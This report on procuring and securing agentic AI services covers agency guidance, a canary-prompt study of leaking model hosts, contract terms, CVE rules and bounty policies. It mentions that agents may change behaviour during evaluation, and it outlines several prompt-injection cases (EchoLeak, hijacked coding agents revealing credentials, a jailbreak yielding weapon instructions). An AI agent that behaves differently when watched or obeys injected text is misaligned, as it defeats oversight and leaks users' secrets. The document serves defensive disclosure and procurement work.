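Government agencies have reached a similar view of laboratory tests. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They say current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real use, and that such gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until methods improve.

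The agencies' first recommendation, which follows from that assumption, is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. A mail agent that can open a personnel folder goes against this advice even if no one attacks it. Vendors sell agents for much more than low-risk work, so a buyer who follows the advice strictly will reject many of the products on offer.

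Much of the guidance addresses developers, but the agencies suggest that operators also use it when choosing a product, and a buyer can turn several recommendations into demands:

- The vendor supplies an inventory of the software components in the product, and keeps a list of approved outside tools and versions.
- The product records the agent's actions and tool use by default, in a form people can read, and the agent cannot alter the records.
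- People who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval. The agent does not.
- The agent has its own identity, with the least access its task requires, and cannot change its own privileges.
- When the agent is uncertain it stops and refers the matter to a person, and the operator can return it to an earlier working version.

The agencies set no measurable standard for any of this, so a vendor can claim to follow the guidance without having met one. Their advice on testing is more concrete. They recommend attacking the agent in an isolated environment, varying its tools and level of autonomy, and repeating the tests throughout its life. They also recommend running each task several times, because the agent's worst behaviour may not appear on the first try. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the approach as graduated testing, in which the buyer confirms the agent's privileges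 before deployment and widens its access in stages.

The engineering firm could run such a trial in a week. It would set up a spare mailbox, a folder of invented medical files and an outside address it controls, then connect the agent with exactly the permissions and settings it plans to use. A sensible first check comes from Michael Scott, head of security at Immuta, who asks in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, whether the agent has its own identity or borrows its user's, what it can reach and why, and whether its access ends with the task. Immuta sells data access controls, so Scott has a commercial reason to raise these questions, but borrowed access also let the invented mail agent into the personnel folder.

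The firm would then send the hostile emails, rewording each one that failed, and compare the agent's log with the mail server's to check that the agent's is complete. Someone should also press the stop button halfway through a task and check whether the agent takes any further actions.

A staff member with no experience of such attacks might make 50 attempts. If all of them failed, that would rule out only success rates above about 6% for that person's attacks. The trial is much better at exposing a wrong permission or a missing approval step, which show up on the first or second try. The buyer can also fix these faults without the vendor, so a short trial is worth running even if the buyer could never match a professional attacker.

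### Planted secrets as a test of data-handling claims

A trial in a spare mailbox cannot show what happens to the firm's emails on the vendor's servers. Many vendors promise "zero data retention", meaning that they do not routinely store a request or its answer after processing it. In November 2026, Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, published an outside check that needed no access to anyone's servers.

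Dragos used canaries, which are fake secrets that no honest party has a reason to use. Moore (2026), Dragos's chief research officer, reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the team planted them in about two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings. Each prompt contained its own web link and login keys, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The keys opened real but empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, which logged every use. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace its use to that prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

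The team also mapped the companies that handled a request on its way to the model. It put an image link in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger error messages that would expose the chain of services. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

From July to November, Dragos tested companies that host AI models by planting secrets in the prompts it sent them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three of these companies, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the planted keys within hours. Real customers' requests passed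 through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches were sent with the zero-retention setting. In the largest breach, the attackers had requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, and Dragos infers that they were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. If so, as KBY Technologies note, the attackers took the requests before a retention setting takes effect. Prompts could therefore have been stolen even if the provider kept its promise not to store them.

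Other leaks involved no break-in. On an open marketplace for cheap access to models, some sellers recorded the requests that passed through them and tried the passwords they contained. Dragos also found that an AI laboratory in China, which it did not name, had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. An automatic scanner could have opened the links without anyone keeping the prompts. But in one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

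OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model hosts, acted within days. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it dropped three hosts, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of the access points that hosts offer for particular models, in some cases only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the canary method for continuous use. It did not name the three hosts, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the same three that attackers breached.

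MiniMax, a model developer, offered an innocent explanation for part of what OpenRouter reported. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests, and had opened some of them automatically. It found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, and it has since deleted the links and disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. Even by this account, a customer who chose zero retention had parts of a prompt stored in a security log. The zero-retention setting bound the company that received the request, but another company further along the chain ran its own monitoring.

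A canary reveals a leak only when somebody uses it, so the method misses a thief who copies prompts and waits, or who recognises the bait. An unused canary therefore does not prove that a provider deletes anything. Most buyers also cannot tell from the study whether their own vendor was involved, because the breached hosts remain unnamed. But the study did detect breaches that questionnaires and certificates could easily have missed, since three companies did not know about their own breaches and would have answered an auditor's questions in good faith.

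Dragos recommends that developers plant canaries in what they send and treat any use of one as an incident, and a buyer can do the same. The engineering firm could leave a fake password in its spare mailbox, and later in its real one, provided the account it opens is empty and someone watches for the alarm.

### The case for withholding security detail

Vendors often refuse to share the evidence a careful buyer asks for, and some of their reasons are good. A list of successful attacks shows other attackers what to do, particularly while a fix is still reaching customers. If a vendor describes how its filter recognises injections, attackers can design messages to get past it. Test prompts lose their value once they are public, because developers may train on them. Incident records can contain other customers' data. Vendors also have a more self-interested reason to refuse, since a frank report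 may later be used as evidence against them.

The argument for keeping filters secret is stronger for agents than for most software. Security engineers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, and build it so that only the keys need to stay secret. A filter that is a model has no such key, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who study it are better at getting past it. Still, secrecy delays attackers less than a vendor might hope, since anyone can open an account and practise on the product.

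Most of what a buyer needs to test a vendor's claims would not help an attacker. A vendor can publish the number of attempts, the success rate, the product version, the date, the safeguards in use and whether the attacker could adapt, without publishing the attacks themselves. It can show the full report to a buyer under a confidentiality agreement, or to an outside assessor who publishes only conclusions. Seeing the withheld material can change an assessor's conclusions. METR, an evaluation group, saw examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's risk report and came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a vendor won't give even the number of attempts to a customer bound by confidentiality, the customer is being asked to take the vendor's claims on trust and should factor that into what it is willing to pay.

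### Contract terms that make a claim enforceable

Many software contracts state that the written agreement is the whole agreement. A promise made on the vendor's website or in a sales call then usually has no force as a contract term. The engineering firm should therefore write the promise into the contract. ADThe phrase "industry-standard safeguards" would give the firm almost nothing to enforce, so the wording should be specific enough for an observation to disprove it: "The product will not send a message outside the customer's domain unless a named user has approved that message."

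A notice clause should set a notice period, such as 72 hours, and specify when it starts. If the period starts only when the vendor confirms an incident, a slow investigation can delay notice for months. It is safer for the buyer if the period starts when the vendor has reason to suspect an incident. Neither version would have helped customers of the three hosts that knew nothing, so the clause should also require the vendor to investigate credible reports from outsiders. It should cover incidents at the vendor's suppliers and successful attacks on other customers with the same settings, because the buyer will otherwise learn of those only by chance. Statutory notice periods may apply regardless of the contract.

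The logs need to include what the model read and requested, what the tools returned, and who approved each step. A buyer who insists on zero retention is asking the vendor to delete some of these records. To preserve them, the buyer can have the product write them to storage the buyer controls. The buyer and vendor should also agree on the format and on how long the vendor keeps any records it still holds.

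Audit rights should include permission for the buyer to attack its own deployment, since a vendor's standard terms may forbid security testing or publishing the results. Large vendors seldom let individual customers inspect their premises, but they may agree to provide the full SOC 2 and red-team reports, answer follow-up questions and let the buyer send an assessor after a serious incident. The vendor should also promise to impose the same duties on the companies it uses to run the model. Otherwise, as the Dragos tests showed, a retention promise can fail at a company that has no contract with the buyer.

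Buyers often overlook changes of model. A vendor can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and the buyer's test results then apply only to the old version. A reasonable contract clause gives the buyer 30 days' notice, lets the buyer stay on the old version while repeating the tests, and allows the buyer to leave without penalty if the new version does worse. Vendors need an exception for urgent security repairs, but should notify the buyer afterwards.

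The value of a vendor's contractual promises depends on the remedy for breaking them. Contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, which may be far less than a leaked medical file would cost the buyer, so buyers with bargaining power ask for a higher cap on data incidents. A dentist with two employees lacks that power and will be offered only the standard terms. For a buyer that size, the right to cancel at short notice and take its data along is probably worth more than a warranty it can't afford to enforce in court.

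## When a failure of an agent counts as a vulnerability

If a buyer's trial shows that an agent leaks files, the buyer can change its own settings, but other customers won't learn about the fault unless someone publishes it where they will look. For most software, that place is the CVE list. Each record gives one vulnerability a number, names at least one affected product and links to a public source, so vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same fault. Many companies also run scanners that check their installed software against these records and flag versions that need an update. These scanners usually miss faults that have no CVE number.

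### Who assigns a CVE number

Only organisations authorised by the CVE Program can assign CVE numbers. They include software vendors, open-source foundations, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. They all follow the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25.

Under these rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A broader clause adds any conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. In practice, a fault should not count if it gives an attacker no extra access, no way to disrupt the service and no way to violate any other security policy.

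An authority should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product within its remit, and the vulnerability is public or probably will be. It should do so whether or not a fix exists. It may not refuse merely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If it cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the number anyway.

The vendor usually decides first whether its own product has a vulnerability. Researchers can challenge a refusal to assign a number most easily once the vulnerability is public. If the vendor then declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must judge the case. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another authority assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Before publication, a researcher has to open a formal dispute if the vendor denies that a vulnerability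 exists. Since the August revision, a vendor loses its right to decide first if researchers can request a number only by accepting terms that hinder publishing a record, as some bounty rules might.

### Why hosted agents often have no number

Many agents run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can fix a fault for every customer at once, but the CVE system developed around software that customers install and update themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance has criticised CVE's older criteria for excluding types of online service that were becoming more common. A 2024 rewrite made the rules technology-neutral, as CVE Board members explained on the podcast We Speak CVE.

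Vendors of hosted agents can still avoid a CVE number without breaking the rules, because only vulnerabilities that somebody makes public get one. The CVE Program recommends publication if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. This recommendation is not binding, and a vendor that has already repaired its servers can easily conclude that customers have nothing left to do. It can also decide that the harm was not significant.

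Customers may still have a lot to do, however. If the engineering firm in the earlier example learned that its mail agent had been open to hidden instructions from March to May, it could search those months' logs, find the leaked medical file and tell the employee. To do this, the firm needs the dates of the exposure more than the affected version numbers.

Some vendors do publish records for hosted agents. In November 2026, Amazon published one for Kiro Web, a coding agent that runs on the company's servers. According to the record, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a stranger might have been able to run commands in a subscriber's hosted workspace. Amazon had already fixed the fault, and customers did not have to do anything. A tag marks records that cover only hosted services, so a security team can separate them from those that require an update.

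### CWE-1427, the weakness behind prompt injection

A CVE number identifies one fault in a particular product, whereas a CWE number identifies a type of fault. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, added CWE-1427 in November 2024 under the name "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that put outside data into a model's prompt in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing the data from the developer's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427* allows authorities to use the class for real vulnerabilities, although its status is still "Incomplete".

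CWE-1427 is the weakness that makes prompt injection attacks possible. A related weakness, CWE-1426, covers products that do not adequately check a model's output. The invented mail agent had both. Its software copied a stranger's hidden text into the prompt, then carried out the model's request to send a file without first checking the request.

If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, almost every agent that reads outside text has this weakness to some degree. The term "prompt injection" therefore describes how an attack got in, but whether a particular product has a vulnerability depends on what the attacker can do next.

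### EchoLeak and the hijacked coding agents

Vendors have treated similar failures differently. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE number, but no CVE numbers were given to three hijacks of coding agents that the security researcher Aonan Guan reported with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University.

| Product | What an attacker could obtain | Vendor's response | CVE number |
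|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Sensitive data available to the assistant | Repair on Microsoft's servers | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Access keys and tokens | One tool blocked; warning in the documentation | None |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The key to the project's Gemini account | Extra instructions to the model | None |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Access tokens | Further restrictions under study | None |

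Researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, according to Windows Central. Customers did not have to install anything to get the fix. An attack did not require the victim to click anything, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability outside research.

Microsoft published the CVE record on June 11, 2025, after the fix. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and described the vulnerability in one sentence, without version numbers (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Customers could learn from the record that the vulnerability was serious, but not when it began or whether their own data had leaked.

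The coding agents work inside GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. Outsiders can propose changes or report problems there, and the agents read these submissions. Guan found that an outsider's text could make an agent reveal its credentials. A thief could use them to change a project's code or run up its bills, depending on what the credentials permit.

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that the company asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid $100 and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, slightly above Microsoft's rating for EchoLeak. GitHub paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid $1,337, though some early reports said the amount was undisclosed. When Guan published the findings on April 15, none of the three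 companies had assigned a CVE number or issued an advisory, a vendor's public notice of a vulnerability and its remedy.

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) reports the vendors' stated reasons. Anthropic replied that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report, saying that it could not reproduce the flaw and that this was a known issue without significant security risk. After Guan sent evidence from the product's own code that GitHub had tried to prevent such leaks, GitHub reopened the report and called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation". Google accepted the report. These replies explain why Anthropic and GitHub did not consider the problem an ordinary bug, but none directly explains the missing CVE numbers, and none of the companies answered Lyons's questions.

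Developers often keep a tool at a fixed version so that an update cannot break their work. Guan told Lyons that some users were doing this with a vulnerable version. Without a CVE number or an advisory, they were not alerted to the vulnerability or prompted to replace credentials that might already have been stolen. A warning in Anthropic's documentation reached only those who reread it. GitHub's agent is a partial exception, because it runs on GitHub's own servers and users cannot stay on an old version.

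An update alone would not have made these users safe. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, and that Google's agent kept the same powers as before (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). A record that listed only a "fixed" version would therefore have been misleading. A useful advisory would have told projects to stop running the agent on strangers' contributions, or to remove the credentials it didn't need.

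All three cases look like vulnerabilities under the current CVE test. A stranger gained access to secrets, the products were publicly released, and users needed to act. Anthropic has the best counterargument, since an authority may decline to treat a well-documented and widely known default as a vulnerability. But Anthropic revised its security warning after Guan's report, so it is doubtful that users knew the risk well enough before then. Once Guan had published, a researcher could probably also have asked a Root to review the vendors' refusal.

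### Whether to publish every successful prompt injection

The case for publishing every successful prompt injection as a vulnerability rests on five premises:

1. A successful injection lets an outsider make an agent break its owner's security policy, which fits the CVE definition.
2. The damage is the same as from any other vulnerability. A stolen credential works equally well however the thief got it.
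3. Users can protect themselves only if they know about the problem.
4. Security teams and their scanners rely on CVE records and advisories for that knowledge.
5. Vendors that may choose to stay silent often will.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* makes most of this argument about the Guan reports but does not extend it to every successful injection. The second and fourth premises are strong. Guan's three cases give the fifth some support, but EchoLeak and Kiro Web show that vendors sometimes publish even when customers don't have to do anything. The first premise is the weakest, because a successful injection can change what a model writes without giving the attacker anything.

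Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, rejected the conclusion in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025). He starts from the claim that nobody can fix prompt injection. When a vendor blocks one prompt, someone finds another, often the same day. He argues that reporting each prompt privately and then announcing a fix gives customers a false sense of security. It also hides the vendor's choice between a powerful agent and a safer one, which customers need to understand before deciding how much access to give the agent.

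Bargury compares malicious prompts to malware. When security companies find a new virus, they quickly publish a fingerprint of it so that others can block it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows. Nobody calls malware "fixed" as a result. Private disclosure is still appropriate when a vendor has made a mistake in an agent's architecture, such as connecting two parts that it should have kept apart.

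Bargury and Guan both want customers to know the risk, so Bargury is not defending the silence that Guan complained about. Guan also describes the deeper problem as architectural. They differ over what counts as useful notice. Bargury favors an open demonstration of what an attacker could do with a hijacked agent, while Guan also wants an advisory that warns the people who use a particular tool.

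The comparison with malware is weakest on publication. A virus's fingerprint helps defenders recognise the virus without helping anyone write one. A prompt's fingerprint would be nearly useless, because changing one word of the prompt changes the fingerprint, and anyone who has the full prompt can use it to attack. Publishing the full prompt on the day of discovery would therefore expose every user who had not yet restricted the agent.

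Even if no one can fix prompt injection, as Bargury assumes, vendors can still repair particular products. In July 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described an attack that made Anthropic's hosted Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed a browsing ability that the attack needed. The model could presumably still be deceived, but it could no longer reveal the user's details in that way. Anthropic paid no bounty, telling the researchers that it had already found the problem itself.

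A CVE number also doesn't imply that a fix exists, since authorities should assign numbers even when there is no fix. Bargury could answer that many customers will still assume the vendor has dealt with any problem that has a number. That seems likely, and it is a reason to state in the CVE record when a fix is only partial.

The current rules of the CVE Program come close to Bargury's distinction. Under these rules, general-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability. A way around an inherently imperfect defence usually isn't one either, as the August 2026 revision clarified. By analogy, new wording that gets past an injection filter should not receive a CVE number, but the route by which a deceived agent hands over a credential should, because the vendor can close it by removing a tool or a permission. Authorities should also assign separate numbers only to faults that a vendor can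 fix separately, so fifty prompts that exploit the same route need only one record. On this reading, the proposal to publish every successful injection would produce too many records, but Guan's findings still deserved some.

### Harder cases

A trick that works only one time in fifty can still be a vulnerability, because the CVE rules set no minimum success rate and an attacker can keep trying. But it is harder to confirm. If the attempts are independent, a vendor that tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no successes and may honestly answer that it cannot reproduce the problem. The vendor would need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. GCVE's *CWE-1427* recommends running the same test several times, and testing again whenever the model changes. A researcher who reports such a trick should therefore give the prompt, the number of attempts and the exact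 model version.

An attack that works on every vendor's model does not fit the vulnerability numbering system well. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, and products that do not should each have their own. But models from different companies may fail in the same way because their developers trained them similarly, even if they share no code. Numbering every product built on every model separately would give security teams too many near-identical records to handle, and a single number for "language models" would be too broad to act on.

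It makes more sense to give a separate number to each product in which the trick has consequences. Guan's attack pattern worked on three agents, and each vendor had to fix its own, so three records would have been reasonable. A record can also name the models involved. Amazon's record for Kiro Web lists the combination of its software with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, which is more useful than attributing the problem to either the software or the models alone.

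Almost every harmful prompt injection depends on some permission that the buyer granted, so a vendor should not dismiss a report for that reason alone. A better test is whether the buyer changed a safe default. An insecure default should usually count as a vulnerability, particularly if it is surprising or poorly documented, but a well-documented change by an authorised user should not.

By that test, the engineering firm's vendor could fairly point out that the firm had switched off approval for outgoing mail. The vendor would have a weaker case if the agent automatically received all of the office manager's access rights and the vendor had not documented this.

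A deployer can also take responsibility for its own settings. The developers of nnU-Net, software that analyses medical images, used Anthropic's coding agent to sort incoming problem reports, with a setting that let any GitHub user reach it. A stranger could have steered the agent into changing or commenting on reports in the project's name. In May 2026, a CVE record listed nnU-Net, not Anthropic's agent, as the affected product, and the project fixed the problem in version 2.4.1. The record directed the warning to the party that could change the setting, but other projects with the same setting would not see themselves listed as affected.

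The last case is a jailbreak with no data at stake, in which a user persuades a model to write something its developer has forbidden. If the result is a rude poem, nobody has gained access to anything, and the jailbreak should not receive a CVE number. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon is also a poor fit for a CVE number, although it could do far more harm than many numbered vulnerabilities. The danger is to people outside the system, and no software update at a customer's site would reduce it. The flaw is serious, but it is one for the developer's safety team to handle. If the same trick lets a user read another customer's files, it does count as a vulnerability, because the user has crossed a security boundary.

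### How often agent failures receive a number

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, part of a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, compiles round-ups of AI-related incidents. Its report for January 1 to April 11, 2026 covers eight incidents, one of which had a CVE number. The others may lack one because an AI-related incident need not involve a vulnerability in a vendor's product. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that in one of the incidents, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as tools to breach Mexican government agencies, which would not require a vulnerability in either product. The project also describes the round-up as not exhaustive, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how often incidents receive CVE numbers.

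Malicious software updates are also hard to classify. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the compromised version was available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. Authorities may assign a vulnerability number to a compromise like this, but they don't have to.

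The number of records under CWE-1427 is another partial measure. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, listed 19 in mid-October 2026. An older listing, also titled *CWE-1427*, had seven, most from October and November 2025. The number has grown but is still very small compared with the 3,924 CVE records of all kinds that, by GCVE's figures, Microsoft alone had published in the previous 180 days.

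The ten most recent records in GCVE's list cover products from GitLab, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller developers. In six of them, the product's maker assigned the vulnerability's number. The US cyber security agency CISA had assessed nine of the ten. It recorded no known exploitation for eight and only a public demonstration for the other. A record can be slow to appear even after a flaw is public. Researchers disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, on March 5, 2026, but the security company VulnCheck didn't publish the flaw's CVE record until August 18.

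A count of CWE-1427 records misses some of the most important cases and includes some that probably do not belong. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, the general class for injection, so a search for CWE-1427 does not find it. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* counted 17 records in November, including one for a fault in building-control software that appears unrelated to language models. A buyer who wants to know an agent's history should therefore search by product name and read the vendor's documentation for warnings that never became CVE records.

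## How researchers and vendors handle a reported flaw

Most advisories and CVE records begin with a private message from a researcher to a vendor. The process that follows, coordinated disclosure, developed around software faults that anyone can reproduce and a vendor can remove. But a fault in a model may appear in some attempts and not others, may remain after an attempted fix, and may also exist in other companies' models.

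### The steps of a report and what a model changes

Suppose the researcher who tested the mail agent from a trial account wants to report that it sent her a dummy file. As with any software, she describes the steps she took and the harm they could cause. She also has to record which model she tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the researcher reached it, and her location, because laws differ between places. The access route matters because the same model can be offered in several ways, as Claude is on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms Longpre and colleagues compared have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box, so the vendor may have to write back for details before it can start on the report.

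Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but other vendors may never send a human reply. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, suggest that vendors may not respond because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Understaffing could also explain the lack of response.

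The vendor's staff then triage the report by trying to repeat the attack and judging how serious it is. A conventional bug usually works every time on a given version, but an attack on a model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. For this reason, OpenAI (2026) requires that a hijack of an agent succeed at least 50% of the time to qualify for its safety bounty. The rule filters out many flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that are still dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. Luck can also decide cases near the threshold. If an attack works exactly half the time, ten attempts have a 38% chance of producing fewer than five successes.

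Vendors usually also decide how severe a flaw is, often using criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to rate flaws as less severe. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that outsiders can criticize, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

A vendor may repair a flaw by filtering what goes into or comes out of the model, tightening the model's standing instructions, changing the surrounding software, or retraining the model. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, accepts any of these in principle under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It judges a repair by how well it holds up, and may keep a case open if simply rewording the attack gets past the new filter. Because retraining is slow and expensive, Mindgard will consider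 giving a vendor more time for it, provided the vendor protects users with a filter in the meantime.

The difficulty of these repairs is disputed. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because blocking the known members of a class is much easier than stopping an attacker who studies the block and adapts. For the mail agent, the vendor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can change the software so that the agent cannot send stored files while handling a stranger's message.

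Researchers normally publish a flaw after the vendor has fixed it. If the fix is only a filter, the full prompt may never be safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep the prompts and harmful outputs confidential but be free to describe their work in general terms once the vendor has made a fix or a set period has passed. Customers would then know that a problem existed, but not enough to check whether the fix works.

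When several flaws share a cause, researchers lose out most on credit and payment. Under its public bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It is also working on a general fix for attacks that bypass the approval prompt in Claude Code, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. This is a reasonable way to count reports, but a researcher who finds a new way past the prompt now has little to gain by reporting it.

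### What 264 vendors accept

Researchers can take these steps only if the vendor gives them somewhere to send a report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine product categories. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and the standard file in which websites list a security contact.

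The researchers found 168 policies and divided the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers took 422 passages from those vendors' policies and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 randomly chosen passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that allows for agreement by chance) of 0.82. One of them then coded the rest. The researchers also sorted the companies into three groups.

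| Group | Companies | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 encourage AI reports and explain the rules; 29 list AI products or flaws in a general policy; 8 offer a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | 66 have their own policies that never mention AI; 49 use a bounty platform whose forms may include AI categories |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no channel for any kind of flaw; 7 refuse reports about AI |

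The label "restrictive" makes the last group look more hostile than it is. Nearly all of these companies have no reporting channel, and a few may have one that the researchers missed. A vendor may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy did not, but the company had repaired a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The groups therefore show what a researcher can know before writing to a vendor more than how the vendor would respond.

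Few policies describe their scope in detail. Nine accept flaws that expose data to the wrong person, and none excludes them. Ten accept prompt injection and four exclude it. Three accept jailbreaks and eight exclude them, while one accepts hallucinations and six exclude them. Vendors tend to accept a flaw when it breaks a security boundary and reject it when it only produces bad text, which is roughly the same distinction as in the CVE rules.

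In explaining why they excluded AI flaws, vendors more often wrote that a flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight times) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven) than that flaws were hard to reproduce (five) or repair (two). Pay does not explain the exclusions. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most, and four paid less.

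Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but few bounty programmes accept reports of these problems. The comparison is loose, because the incident database depends heavily on press coverage and journalists hear about an offensive chatbot more easily than about a stolen key. The study also covers only the period up to August 2025, and at least one of the policies it criticises has changed a good deal since.

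### Bounties and publication rules at the largest companies

OpenAI used to argue that flaws in models were a poor fit for bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The programme covers hidden instructions that hijack an agent and make it leak a user's data. It also covers other harmful actions an agent takes, if the researcher can show that material harm is plausible.

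Before this programme, OpenAI had no obvious paid channel for reporting a flaw that involved no attacker, such as an agent mailing the wrong document. Such a report could now qualify for a reward. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, put the top reward at $20,000 and called the programme the first of its kind from a major AI company. Google already had a separate programme for abuse risks, so whether OpenAI's was the first depends on how narrowly the category is defined.

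| Company | Main scope for AI flaws | Jailbreaks | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws in its systems; abuse of agents | Occasional private programmes | Up to $100,000 for security, $20,000 for safety | On a timeline agreed after a repair or mitigation |
| Anthropic | Infrastructure and code | Email, a paid programme under a confidentiality agreement, and an open unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | $100, at Anthropic's discretion, if the report leads to a warning in the documentation | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
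| Google | Three of four categories of prompt attack; theft of models | Feedback buttons in the product | $1,337 for the agent hijack that Guan reported | In coordination with Google |

The $100,000 ceiling for security flaws dates from 2025, when SecurityWeek reported it. Anthropic's rate for documentation changes is the same amount it paid Guan. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted agent may get paid but see no public record of it.

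Microsoft changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to adjust how it rates and pays for them. It publishes a separate severity table for AI systems, with definitions of the attacks it covers. A researcher can therefore estimate how Microsoft will rate a finding before sending it, which is rarely possible when a vendor does not publish its criteria.

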